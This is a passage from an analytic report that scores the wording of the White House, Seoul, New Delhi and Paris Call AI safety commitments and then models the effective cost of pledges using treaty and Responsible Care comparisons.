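**Societal risk research** scores 0 for precision. Companies "commit generally" to empowering trust and safety teams, advancing safety research and privacy, protecting children, and working to manage AI's risks. If a company halved its trust and safety team and gave the remaining staff better software, critics would call that a breach, the company could say it had empowered the team, and nothing in the text would settle the argument. The promise to advance safety research might deserve a 1, since a company that did no such research would break it.

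Wang and colleagues called this commitment the clearest case of vagueness in the pledge. To score it, they had to write their own test: whether a company identified a trust and safety team, and whether its documents indicated that the team had adequate resources or the authority to address risks. The test is sensible, but the companies never agreed to it. On child protection, they gave Meta credit for working with two child-safety organizations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The commitment's wording doesn't specify how a coder should weigh that work against the encryption.

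Treaties contain similar promises. Abbott and colleagues cite the labor agreement attached to the North American Free Trade Agreement, which requires governments to "provide for high labor standards". They observe that many treaty provisions are too general for anyone to assess compliance meaningfully. According to the US State Department's manual, very general undertakings with no criteria for performance often indicate that the parties did not intend to be legally bound.

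Vagueness also makes it harder to score the companies' conduct. Two members of Wang's team independently judged 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6 percent. They named ambiguous wording as a core source of their disagreements. Correcting for chance agreement, based on the about 53 percent of points that companies earned in the final scores, gives a Cohen's kappa of roughly 0.5.

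### How one product can fall in or out of scope

The scope clause limits the commitments on red-teaming, weight security, third-party reporting, marking and public reporting, which include the two most precise commitments. It does not limit the two vaguest ones.

The language model Inflection-2, which Inflection AI announced in November 2023, illustrates the difference between the July and September versions. In *Inflection-2*, the company said it had been the first to sign the July commitments. It also called the model "the second most capable LLM in the world today", according to *Inflection AI Unveils ‘Second Most Capable LLM in the World’ Inflection-2* (2023). By the company's own account, Inflection-2 was behind the industry frontier, so the July pledge did not require Inflection to red-team the model or publish a report on it.

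The September clause would instead have compared Inflection-2 with the company's own best model. Inflection-2 outperformed its predecessor, Inflection-1, so it would have been in scope and both duties would have applied.

The phrase "current industry frontier" in the July clause is also ambiguous. If "current" means July 2023, the threshold stays at about the level of GPT-4, and nearly every later flagship model exceeds it. If it means the date of each release, the threshold rises with every advance, and the clause covers only a new leader. Inflection-2 probably falls outside the clause on both readings, since the one model ahead of it was presumably GPT-4. A mid-ranking model released in 2026 would be covered on the first reading but not on the second.

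The September clause compares a new model with the most advanced one the company has "produced", whether or not the public can use it, so a developer could keep its best model for internal use and release a weaker one outside the clause's scope. Both clauses also cover only models that are "overall" more powerful, so a model that was unusually good at designing pathogens but mediocre at everything else could fall outside both.

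The September version widened the scope but added hedges. Companies must give significant attention to risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". Each company judges relevance for itself, so the force score for this part of the red-teaming commitment drops from 3 to 2. The White House text also twice mentions consistency with "contractual obligations". This doesn't lower the score because the phrase appears only in a statement of belief and a sentence about what a forum "can" do, and neither creates a duty. The phrase could be a serious loophole if it qualified a duty, because companies write their own contracts.

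Scope was still a problem three years later. Nolan wrote that the unpublished federal framework of August 2026 reportedly covers closed-source models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities that pose national security risks, and that, according to a person familiar with the briefing, officials had not clearly defined either term. However, President Trump's order of June 2026 authorized the director of the National Security Agency to determine which models count, whereas nobody outside the company has that authority under the 2023 clauses.

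### No deadline, monitor or reporting date

The White House said the companies were undertaking the commitments "immediately", but none of the eight has a deadline. This matters most for promises to develop something, because a company that hasn't finished a promised watermark can always say the work is under way, and there is no date by which it has clearly broken its promise.

The text also doesn't name anyone to monitor the companies. An Associated Press report in Fortune (2023) noted on the day of the announcement that some commitments called for third-party oversight without detailing who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The red-teaming commitment gives outside experts no power to delay a release. Ee and O'Brien added that the commitments don't specify how test results should affect the decision to release a model, or whether anyone senior must see the results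 first.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, a 2026 comparison of AI governance arrangements, reaches a similar conclusion about voluntary commitments in general. It rates them as failing on four of six measures and strained on the other two, partly because the companies choose the evaluation criteria and can revise the commitments on their own. It also credits the companies with investing more in safety than any law required.

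Finally, no company has to report on the pledge as a whole by any date. Public reporting covers individual models, and a company can describe a model in detail without mentioning its insider threat program or its work with governments, so outsiders have had to ask for that information. Emails published by the Brennan Center (2025) include a December 2024 request to Amazon's press office for a statement on its voluntary AI commitments, seventeen months after Amazon signed them. An Amazon spokesperson replied that the company was still waiting on information because of unexpected absences, and promised a response by the following week.

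### Was there a good reason for loose wording?

Abbott and colleagues observe that vague treaty language is usually deliberate. The drafters of the White House commitments had at least three possible reasons to be vague: speed, scientific uncertainty, and the variety of companies involved.

The White House obtained the July pledge less than three months after its May meeting with chief executives. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) argued that binding rules would take time and that the pledge offered some accountability in the meantime. The pledge describes the evaluation of models as "an open area of scientific inquiry", so a detailed testing protocol written in 2023 might have committed companies to methods that soon proved useless. The signatories eventually ranged from OpenAI to Adobe and Palantir, which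 build and sell very different products.

A later pledge provides a partial test of these reasons. In September 2024, the White House (2024) announced commitments to reduce AI-generated sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented. The same scales give these scores:

| 2024 commitment | Companies | Force of wording | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source datasets responsibly and safeguard them from abusive images | Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Common Crawl, Microsoft, OpenAI | 4 | 2 | 0 |
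| Use feedback loops and repeated stress tests in development | The same companies except Common Crawl | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Remove nude images from training datasets | The same companies except Common Crawl | 2 | 3 | 0 |

All three score at least 2 for precision, while two of the eight commitments from 2023 score below 2. The third is the most concrete because removing nude images from a dataset is a recognizable act, unlike "protecting children". It is also the only one that lets companies decide whether to act, since they promise to do it "when appropriate and depending on the purpose of the model".

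This pledge makes speed look like a weak excuse. The White House issued a call to action on image-based abuse in May 2024 and announced the commitments about four months later, which was slower than in 2023 but still much faster than Congress usually passes a law.

The 2024 pledge also dealt with differing business models by listing the companies behind each promise. Common Crawl, a nonprofit that collects web pages that others use to train models, signed only the promise about datasets. Wang and colleagues recommended this kind of targeting after finding that the 2023 pledge asked even companies that largely don't develop models to strengthen protection of model weights. But they were too generous in citing Meta and Microsoft as companies with different obligations under the 2024 pledge, because the announcement mentions Meta only for things it was already doing or had recently done, such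 as removing about 63,000 Instagram accounts linked to attempted sextortion.

Scientific uncertainty is a better defense, but only for some provisions. Nobody in 2023 could have said with confidence what adequate testing for biological risks involved, whereas developers in 2024 knew how to filter images out of a dataset. Uncertainty doesn't explain why the drafters didn't say which flaws a bug bounty must cover, or why they set no reporting date. Wang and colleagues suggested that companies publish a report, six months after making a pledge, on what they had done about each commitment. The White House could have asked for that in 2023 without settling any scientific question.

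More specific wording may have discouraged some companies from signing. Engadget's *White House gets voluntary commitments from AI companies to curb deepfake porn* reported that Apple, Amazon, Google and Meta were absent from the 2024 commitments. All four had signed the 2023 pledge. They may have objected to the wording or preferred their own programs against image abuse, but the announcement gives no reason. The 2024 pledge also had no deadline or monitor, so the companies that did sign could still judge their own performance.

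## How do the 2024 Seoul commitments score on wording?

The Seoul text has an opening paragraph, eight numbered paragraphs and a few closing definitions. The numbered paragraphs come under three outcomes: companies manage the risks of their models, hold themselves accountable for doing so, and are open about it with outsiders. Each list of duties follows the words "They will", so the verbs are mostly firm.

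One sentence in the opening paragraph weakens nearly all of the commitments. In the full text that AGORA reproduces, the companies' approaches to meeting the outcomes, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", "may evolve in the future", as long as the companies publish their reasons. If this lets a company depart from the paragraphs themselves, the company decides for itself when the exception applies, and none of the eight paragraphs can score above 2 for force. The table therefore gives two force scores, one for the passage alone and one that takes this sentence into account.

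| Passage | Decisive phrase | Force alone | Force with the "evolve" clause | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening: safety framework | "by the upcoming AI Summit in France" | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Opening: best practices | "affirm their commitment to implement current best practices" | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Opening: explaining changes | "including their reasons, through public updates" | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
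| I. Risk assessment | "including before deploying that model or system" | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| II. Thresholds | "Set out thresholds" | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| III. Safeguards | "Articulate how risk mitigations will be identified and implemented" | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| IV. Halting a model | "only if they assess" | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| V. Investment | "Continually invest in advancing their ability" | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
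| VI. Internal governance | "assigning roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| VII. Public transparency | "except insofar as doing so would increase risk" | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| VIII. Role of outsiders | "Explain how, if at all" | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

As with the White House table, the scores are this reference's own unchecked reading of each central promise, and legal force is 1 throughout.

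The promises about particular models score 3 at most because they cover only frontier models, which the text defines as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A company that trails the leaders could argue that its best model falls outside this definition, much as Inflection-2 probably fell outside the July 2023 pledge. Promises about a company's documents and procedures don't depend on any one model, so they can score 4.

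### The duty to publish a framework

The duty to publish a safety framework has the highest scores in the table and is the easiest to check. Companies had to publish by the French summit of February 2025, whereas none of the eight White House commitments had a deadline. The day after the summit, anyone could see whether a company had published its framework.

Precision scores no higher than 3 because the text doesn't define "severe risks" or say how detailed a framework must be. The deadline also applied only once, and companies don't have to review their framework or publish a new one by any later date. The four companies that signed on 7 February 2025 had only days to comply, so presumably they either had a framework nearly ready or were making a promise they would struggle to keep.

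The text did not assign anyone at the Paris summit to receive the frameworks. According to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* from RUSI, a British defense think tank, participating organizations hastily arranged offsite presentations on companies' frameworks in hotels around Paris.

The list of best practices in the same paragraph covers the eight White House subjects in one sentence, with less detail. The White House text requires a report for every significant new release within its scope, whereas the Seoul list requires companies only to "publicly report" capabilities and limitations, without saying for which releases. One item became firmer, because the promise to deploy ways of marking AI-made audio and images no longer depends on a company finishing its watermark. The promise "to work toward information sharing" still has a weak verb and would score 1 by itself.

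### Thresholds that each company sets

Under paragraph II, companies must set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and must monitor how close their models are to reaching them. A closing note adds that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." This helps outsiders only a little, because a company could choose a threshold that any competent tester could check, such as a certain score on a test of biological knowledge, and set it so high that no model would reach it for years. The note also uses "should" and doesn't specify who must be able to make the assessment.

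Companies may define thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, where they deploy the model, or "implemented safeguards". If a threshold accounts for safeguards, a company can bring a dangerous model back below it by adding a filter. Whether the model falls below the threshold then depends on how well the company believes the filter works.

The commitments state that thresholds "should align with relevant international agreements" that a company's home government has joined, which left room for governments to set limits later. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced at the end of the Seoul summit that 27 nations would work on shared thresholds. An agreement on these would have given outsiders some influence over the level of risk that companies accept, although the commitments state only that companies' thresholds "should" align with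 it. TVC News reported that governments and companies had expected the 2025 Paris summit to define such red lines, but that the summit "went the other way".

Without shared limits, two companies could test equally capable models, reach opposite conclusions about whether the risk was tolerable, and both keep the promise. Paragraph II therefore scores only 2 for precision, even though its basic instruction is clear.

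### The promise to halt

Paragraph IV contains the most demanding sentence in either pledge, a promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if the company cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. This promise is weaker than it sounds on its own, because the rest of the paragraph lets the company judge whether the risks are below the thresholds.

The paragraph requires companies to write down the processes they "intend to follow" when a model reaches a threshold. These processes must allow further development and deployment "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". "They" refers to the companies, so the condition depends on their own assessment of the risk, whether or not that assessment is correct.

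Suppose a developer sets its threshold at a model that could give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. Tests suggest that its new model could do so. The developer adds a filter, concludes that the remaining risk is below the threshold and releases the model. Outside researchers then show that the filter is easy to bypass. This proves that the developer misjudged the risk, but not that it broke its promise, because it did assess the risk as below the threshold.

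The halt sentence doesn't include "they assess", so critics can argue that, read alone, its condition "if mitigations cannot be applied" could be true whatever the company believes. But the company could reply that a safeguard nobody has found yet is not one that "cannot be applied", and continue developing the model while it looks for one.

A company could also point to the words "In the extreme". These may describe the situation in the rest of the sentence, or they may limit the promise to cases that are extreme in some further sense. Nobody else has the authority to decide which reading is right, so the company can choose the one that suits it. Together with "only if they assess", this makes the promise self-judging, and it scores 2 for force.

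The commitments also score 2 on precision. Shelving a model is a clear enough act, but paragraph II lets each company decide how much risk would trigger it.

A company would still break the promise, on either reading, if it judged a model's risk to be above the threshold and released it anyway. A leaked memo or documents from a lawsuit could reveal this. The clause therefore rules out releasing a model in bad faith, but not judging its risk too leniently. If the text read "only if their home government assesses", force would rise to 3 and delegation would no longer be 0.

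### "If at all" and "as appropriate"

Paragraph VIII requires a company to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing the risks of its models, judging whether its framework is adequate, and checking whether it follows that framework. A company can therefore keep this commitment by stating that it involves no outsiders in any of these activities, though it would break the commitment by not addressing the subject.

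This is the only numbered paragraph to score 3 for precision, because a reader can easily check whether an explanation covers the three subjects. It also requires very little. An embarrassing explanation might pressure a company to involve someone, but the paragraph doesn't require the explanation to be public.

The phrase "as appropriate" appears four times in paragraphs I to VIII:

- In paragraph I, it qualifies the duty to assess risks before and during training. A company can wait until it is ready to deploy the model.
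- Later in paragraph I, it qualifies the advice to consider the results of internal and external evaluations. A company can disregard an outside evaluator's findings.
- In paragraph II, it qualifies the advice to seek input on thresholds from home governments. A company can set them without consulting its government.
- In paragraph VII, it qualifies the advice to share with trusted actors the details that a company withholds from the public. A company can keep those details to itself.

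Only the first of these changes a score, lowering that part of the risk assessment promise from 3 to 2. The other three sentences already use "should", so they would score 1 even without the phrase. All three concern points where an outsider might learn something or influence a decision, which helps explain the zeros for delegation.

The hedge on evaluations mattered in practice. At the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, four developers had agreed to open their models to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cited a Politico report, published the month before Seoul, that three of the four had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute that access. The Seoul text mentions evaluations by home governments, meaning those of the countries where companies are headquartered, but none of the twenty signatories is headquartered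 in the UK. The institute could qualify as one of the "other bodies their governments deem appropriate", but companies need to consider its results only "as appropriate".

Paragraph VII also has an exception. Companies must be open about how they carry out the earlier paragraphs, unless doing so would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". A company has to weigh its own commercial interests against the public's interest in knowing, and nobody checks its decision.

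### When an approach "evolves"

The "evolve" clause has a narrow and a broad reading. On the narrow reading, a company may change its methods but must still do everything in paragraphs I to VIII. It could replace one biological test with another, for example, but couldn't stop assessing risks before deployment. On the broad reading, the paragraphs are the "approaches", so a company could drop a paragraph if it published its reasons and still met the general outcome. The words "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII" support the broad reading, although the drafters may have intended the narrow one.

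Even the narrow reading gives companies a good deal of freedom. Paragraph IV refers to "pre-defined thresholds", but the text doesn't specify how far in advance a company must define them, and it doesn't forbid changing them later. A company whose model reached a threshold could raise the threshold, publish its reasons and release the model.

Some flexibility was defensible because methods for testing dangerous capabilities were immature in 2024, and a pledge that fixed them in place might have kept companies using bad tests. The duty to explain changes also has some value. A company that weakens its published framework without explaining why breaks the pledge, and outsiders can find out by comparing versions, whereas a change in unpublished practices would be harder to notice. The main weakness is that the text doesn't require companies to explain a change before making it, so critics may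 learn of a higher threshold only after the model is on sale. A notice period of a month or two would have preserved the flexibility while giving outsiders time to object.

### Compared with the White House pledge

The two pledges score similarly on precision, with most provisions at 2. No Seoul provision is as vague as the 2023 promise on societal risk research, which scored 0. But Seoul's promise to "continually invest" in better methods isn't much more precise, since a company could satisfy it by hiring one more researcher a year.

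The scores understate how much stronger Seoul's procedure is than the White House's. Seoul requires companies to assess risks before deployment, compare them with a threshold, follow a written process if a model reaches it, and be open about how they carry out the whole pledge, none of which the White House text required.

Scoring each provision separately misses how the provisions work together. The pledge doesn't set a precise threshold, but it requires each company to write and publish one. Critics can then cite a company's own threshold against it, and the company has to explain publicly if it changes that threshold.

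The "evolve" clause offsets some of this advantage. Most of the eight numbered paragraphs would score at least 3 for force without the clause, compared with half of the White House commitments, but the clause lowers all eight to 2. The White House text has no equivalent clause, although a company can abandon either pledge without penalty.

Neither pledge gives an outsider authority over a company. The Seoul commitments mention outsiders more often, as evaluators, advisers on thresholds and recipients of sensitive information, but each company decides how much to involve them. Every provision in both tables therefore scores 0 on delegation.

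### Has the wording hardened since?

Two sets of company pledges made at international meetings in 2026 do not show a consistent move toward firmer wording. Leading developers announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments at India's AI summit in February, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November. The New Delhi scores are based on published summaries, so they are more provisional than the others.

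| 2026 provision | Force of wording | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Delhi: publish insights into how people use AI | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| New Delhi: strengthen testing across languages and cultures | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Paris Call: comply with national authorities' safety standards | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Paris Call: publish non-sensitive evaluation findings | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Paris Call: disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks | 3 | 2 | 0 |
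| Paris Call: support independent evaluation | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Paris Call: install ways to shut models down | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Paris Call: work on a clear governance structure | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Paris Call: share information on serious incidents | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The thirteen signatories of the New Delhi commitments promised to publish anonymized, aggregated insights into how people use their systems. *The Big Picture* (The Asia Group, 2026) gives the deadline as the next AI summit, in Geneva in 2027. That makes the promise similar in form to Seoul's duty to publish a framework, but companies have more freedom over the contents, and one thin set of statistics might be enough. According to Kumar's *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework?* (2026), companies could share the data directly or through international collaborations.

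The other promise was to improve testing across languages and cultures. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, called it clear but nonbinding and warned that it could become a box-checking exercise. They cited research by Microsoft that found only one test for some languages with millions of speakers. For such a language, a company could claim to have strengthened its testing by adding a second test.

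The announcement also shows why coders need to settle the list of provisions first. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026), the Indian minister introduced "two significant commitments" but listed four, the last three all about multilingual testing. A coder working from the speech could count the same promise three times.

Neither promise deals with the severe risks that the Seoul commitments were about. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) counts 15 references to AI safety in the governments' declaration at Bletchley Park, 14 in Seoul, 6 in Paris and none in New Delhi. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, said that people at the New Delhi summit had discussed dangers such as loss of control with more urgency than ever, but that these "didn't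 make it to the official outcome" (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*).

The Paris Call returned to severe risks. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full text, in which developers commit to support testing by independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The same sentence adds "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that has never given outsiders much access could argue that giving them none now is consistent with its existing practice.

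The promise on shutdown mechanisms is firmer, and it covers training and internal use as well as public release. But companies promise only to have the mechanisms, and the text doesn't specify when they must use them. Seoul's halt clause at least describes a situation in which a company must stop. The Paris Call has no equivalent clause and sets no deadlines for developers. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that it sets no shared risk limits and that the French safety group CeSIA thought it was too weak.

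Some of the Paris Call's wording is softer than Seoul's. In Seoul in 2024, companies said they would assign responsibilities and sufficient resources for managing risk. In the Paris Call, they are "committed to working on" a governance structure that provides for these, though they also added independent oversight. The heading on serious incidents commits the signatories to information sharing and early warning systems, but on sharing timely information they only recognize "the value of strengthening existing reporting arrangements". They also see value in exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

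President Macron's summary, which Stanciuc quotes, sounded firmer. He said everyone had made commitments on independent and public evaluation, and on better sharing of alerts after serious incidents.

The Paris Call has the first delegation score above 0. Its signatories, who include heads of government and chief executives, commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognize, under those authorities' oversight. A stricter coder might still give this a 0 because the text doesn't specify which country's authorities count, and the United States, home to Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, did not sign. Also, where such standards are law, companies already have to comply.

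Coders also need to record which version of the Paris Call they score. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states and ten companies and says it remains open to new endorsements. The Dutch version, dated a day later, lists nine states and nine companies, leaving out the Japanese developer Sakana AI. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) both include "verification" among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian version omits the word. This difference in wording is in the preamble and doesn't change any score here.

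## How can the cost of a pledge be measured against what a company planned anyway?

A promise to spend $3 million on safety testing reads the same whether the company had planned to spend nothing or nearly all of it. Telling these cases apart takes two definitions of cost:

nominal cost = cost of the promised conduct − cost of doing nothing

effective cost = cost of the promised conduct − cost of what the company would have done without the pledge

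Nobody can observe what a company that signed would have done if it hadn't. An analyst therefore has to list the likely possibilities, give each a probability and average the results:

expected effective cost = sum of (probability of each baseline × extra cost the pledge requires in that case)

The extra cost is never less than zero, because a company that would have spent more than the pledge requires can still do so.

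Suppose a pledge requires $3 million of testing. Without it, the company would have spent $2.5 million with probability 0.7 and $1 million with probability 0.3. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

| Spending without the pledge | Probability | Extra spending required | Probability × extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.5 million | 0.7 | $0.5 million | $0.35 million |
| $1 million | 0.3 | $2 million | $0.60 million |
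| Expected effective cost | | | $0.95 million |

The nominal cost is $3 million, but the expected effective cost is less than $1 million. Most of that expected cost comes from the less likely case, in which the company would have cut corners without the pledge.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) estimated, "with very high uncertainty", that a basic outside audit of a frontier developer might cost $300,000 to $600,000, a more thorough one $1 million or more, and the most demanding audits, with continuous access, several million dollars a year. These are nominal costs. The effective cost of promising a thorough audit would be smaller for a developer that already pays for a basic one.

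A pledge that only repeats current practice still has an effective cost if the company might otherwise have cut back. Suppose the company already spends the full $3 million on testing when it signs, but there is a 20 percent chance that competition would otherwise lead it to cut testing to $1 million the following year. Because the pledge rules out that cut, it has an expected effective cost of 0.2 × $2 million, or $400,000, for that year.

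### The cost of a promise to halt

Some promises cost nothing unless a particular event occurs. For a promise to halt a dangerous model, the formula is:

expected effective cost = chance of the trigger × loss from halting × chance that the pledge changes the decision

Suppose there is a 5 percent chance in a given year that a developer's new model will exceed its risk threshold and that no safeguard will bring it back below. Halting would cost the developer $2 billion. In 90 percent of such cases it would halt even without the pledge, for fear of lawsuits or a public outcry, so the pledge changes the decision in the other 10 percent. The expected effective cost is 0.05 × $2 billion × 0.1, or $10 million. The expected nominal cost, which leaves out the last factor, is $100 million.

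The result depends heavily on the trigger. If the developer sets its own threshold and raises it until the chance of reaching it falls to 0.5 percent, the expected effective cost drops to $1 million, even though the wording of the pledge stays the same.

The three factors also depend on one another. Almost any company would shelve a model that was obviously catastrophic, so the pledge matters mainly in borderline cases. In those cases, the company might only have to delay the release by a few months, and the loss would be smaller. An analyst should estimate the loss for cases where the pledge would change the decision, not for the worst case.

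The last factor in measuring depth is the chance that the company would have gone ahead if it had not made the pledge. Whether it would actually halt when the pledge required it to is a separate question of compliance.

### Four ways to estimate a baseline

| Method | Assumption about the company without the pledge | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Practice at signature | It would have carried on as it was | Its practice may already have been changing |
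| Earlier trend | It would have kept changing at the same rate | Something else may have broken the trend |
| Stated plans | It would have done what it said | It may have had a reason to misstate its plans |
| Comparison with non-signers | It would have behaved like companies that did not sign | Signers may have been different from the start |

Downs and colleagues suggested the first two methods for treaties and used them to argue that famous arms control agreements were shallow. The 1972 SALT interim agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of land-based launchers for intercontinental missiles. The United States had none under construction, and the Soviet Union could finish those it was building. The agreement also let both sides add submarine-launched missiles and did little to stop them from improving their existing weapons.

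SALT II, signed in 1979, required significant reductions in both sides' total launchers and bombers, so it looks deeper by that count. But it let the number of land-based missiles with multiple warheads grow by 40 percent by 1985, and total nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 percent. Downs and colleagues quoted the arms control scholar Jozef Goldblat, who used the third method, stated plans, and saw "a remarkable compatibility" between the treaty's limits and the weapons programs both sides had projected.

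The later START treaty cut warheads by about 40 percent, which is a large departure by either of the first two methods. Downs and colleagues hesitated to call it deep because the baseline came from a Soviet political system that no longer existed. They compared this to measuring the depth of NATO by how differently Germany behaved during and after the Second World War. AI companies can change nearly as abruptly when they gain a new owner or product, and a baseline from before the change is then little guide to what they would have done afterward.

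A company's stated plans cover the future, and its earlier safety policies can show what it intended. But a company that expects its pledge to be measured could announce modest plans to make the pledge look demanding, much as a government can make a climate target look ambitious by projecting high emissions without it.

### The ozone treaty and the choice of baseline

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Downs and colleagues considered it shallow despite its large cuts, partly because most of the cuts came before ratification. They relied on the economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler, who argued that the protocol formalized reductions polluters were already willing to make. Murdoch and Sandler's *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer* found that national income and two measures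 of countries' preferences explained most of the variation in CFC cuts in the late 1980s, as one would expect if each country had cut only as much as suited it.

The finding depended on doubtful data. Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, showed that many of the emissions figures were estimates used to fill gaps, and that they overstated the cuts compared with what countries had reported to the United Nations. When Wagner repeated the analysis with the reported figures, the simple relationship between income and cuts did not hold. Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, replied that policymakers could respond only to the information they had at the time, which was the original dataset. That is a reasonable defense of a theory about governments' motives, but it helps less with a baseline, which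 has to estimate what countries would really have emitted.

Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, used the trend method and reached the opposite conclusion. They estimated how CFC production rose with income per person in about 30 countries from 1976 to 1988, before the Montreal Protocol came into force, and projected the pattern forward. They found that production would have tripled over the next fifty years without the protocol.

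Both sides could be partly right. Swanson and Mason found that CFC production stopped rising with income at about $16,000 per person in 1986 dollars. Rich countries near or above that level might have made their early cuts anyway, while poorer countries gave up the most by joining because they would otherwise have produced more for decades. The protocol may have been shallow for some members in 1990 and deep for others by 2020, though a fifty-year projection from thirteen years of data is quite uncertain. An estimate of effective cost therefore needs to specify the signatory and the period.

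### Comparing signers with non-signers: Responsible Care

The best-studied test of a voluntary industry pledge comes from the US chemical industry. Public opinion of the industry fell sharply in the 1980s, especially after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted Responsible Care, a program of ten principles and more than 100 management practices, and made it a condition of membership.

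The program resembled the AI pledges in several ways. Companies chose their own targets and assessed their own progress, and the program did not require outside checks. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and it had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements.

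In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) compared members with non-members. They used the toxic emissions that 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 firms, reported to the US government from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and scored the plant by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

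After Responsible Care began, members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 2 percentage points, while non-members' rose by about 11. Measured against similar plants, members also improved more slowly than non-members. Total emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so using practice at signature as the baseline would have made the program look like a great success.

That second result became statistically insignificant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. This stricter test could detect an effect only from firms that joined or left during the period, and few did. The evidence that the program slowed its members down is therefore weak, but King and Lenox found no sign that it sped them up.

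Firms were also more likely to join if they were dirtier, larger or better known. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an early version of Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's study, notes that this could bias the comparison between members and non-members in either direction. The program would look worse than it was if firms joined because they found it hard to cut pollution and wanted help, and better if they joined because they were going to cut pollution anyway.

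To correct for this, they looked for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant in question. For example, a company under local pressure over a plant in New Jersey may join the program, which then also covers its plant in Louisiana. The pressure in New Jersey shouldn't directly affect pollution in Louisiana, so any change there is more likely to come from the program. The published version, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to comparable plants.

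The same two economists found a much better result for safety. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership in Responsible Care prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69.3 percent. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The size of the benefit is uncertain, but the program's effects on pollution and accidents differed, and a single overall assessment would obscure that.

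These studies measured what the program changed, which depends on compliance as well as depth. If members did no better than non-members, the code may have required little of them, or they may have failed to comply with it. For pollution, the first explanation is at least as plausible, because King and Lenox noted that a firm could meet the code by using less office paper. Outside checks would not have fixed that weakness. The program made third-party certification mandatory from 2005, and Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found no discernible effect on emissions. To measure depth, an analyst should compare what non-signers did with what the text requires, not with what signers did.

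The method is harder to apply to frontier AI. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger observed that in concentrated industries nearly every firm usually joins such a program at the same time, leaving few non-members for comparison. Most leading Western developers signed both AI pledges. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, signed neither, but it operates under a different government and has different access to chips. Non-signers may also copy signers, or face more criticism for not signing. King and Lenox suggested that Responsible Care might have helped non-members improve by drawing attention to them.

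### Why costly promises are harder to keep

In Downs and colleagues' tariff model, two countries each charge a 100 percent tariff unless they agree to lower it. Both gain if both cut tariffs, but each would gain more in the short run by raising its own again while the other's stayed low. If one cheats, both return to high tariffs for a set number of periods. A gain in the next period is worth 95 percent of the same gain now.

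With n periods of punishment, the agreement holds if:

one-time gain from cheating ≤ loss in each period of punishment × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95ⁿ)

The sum in brackets is about 1.85 for two periods. It grows as the punishment gets longer but never exceeds 19, because losses in the distant future count for very little now.

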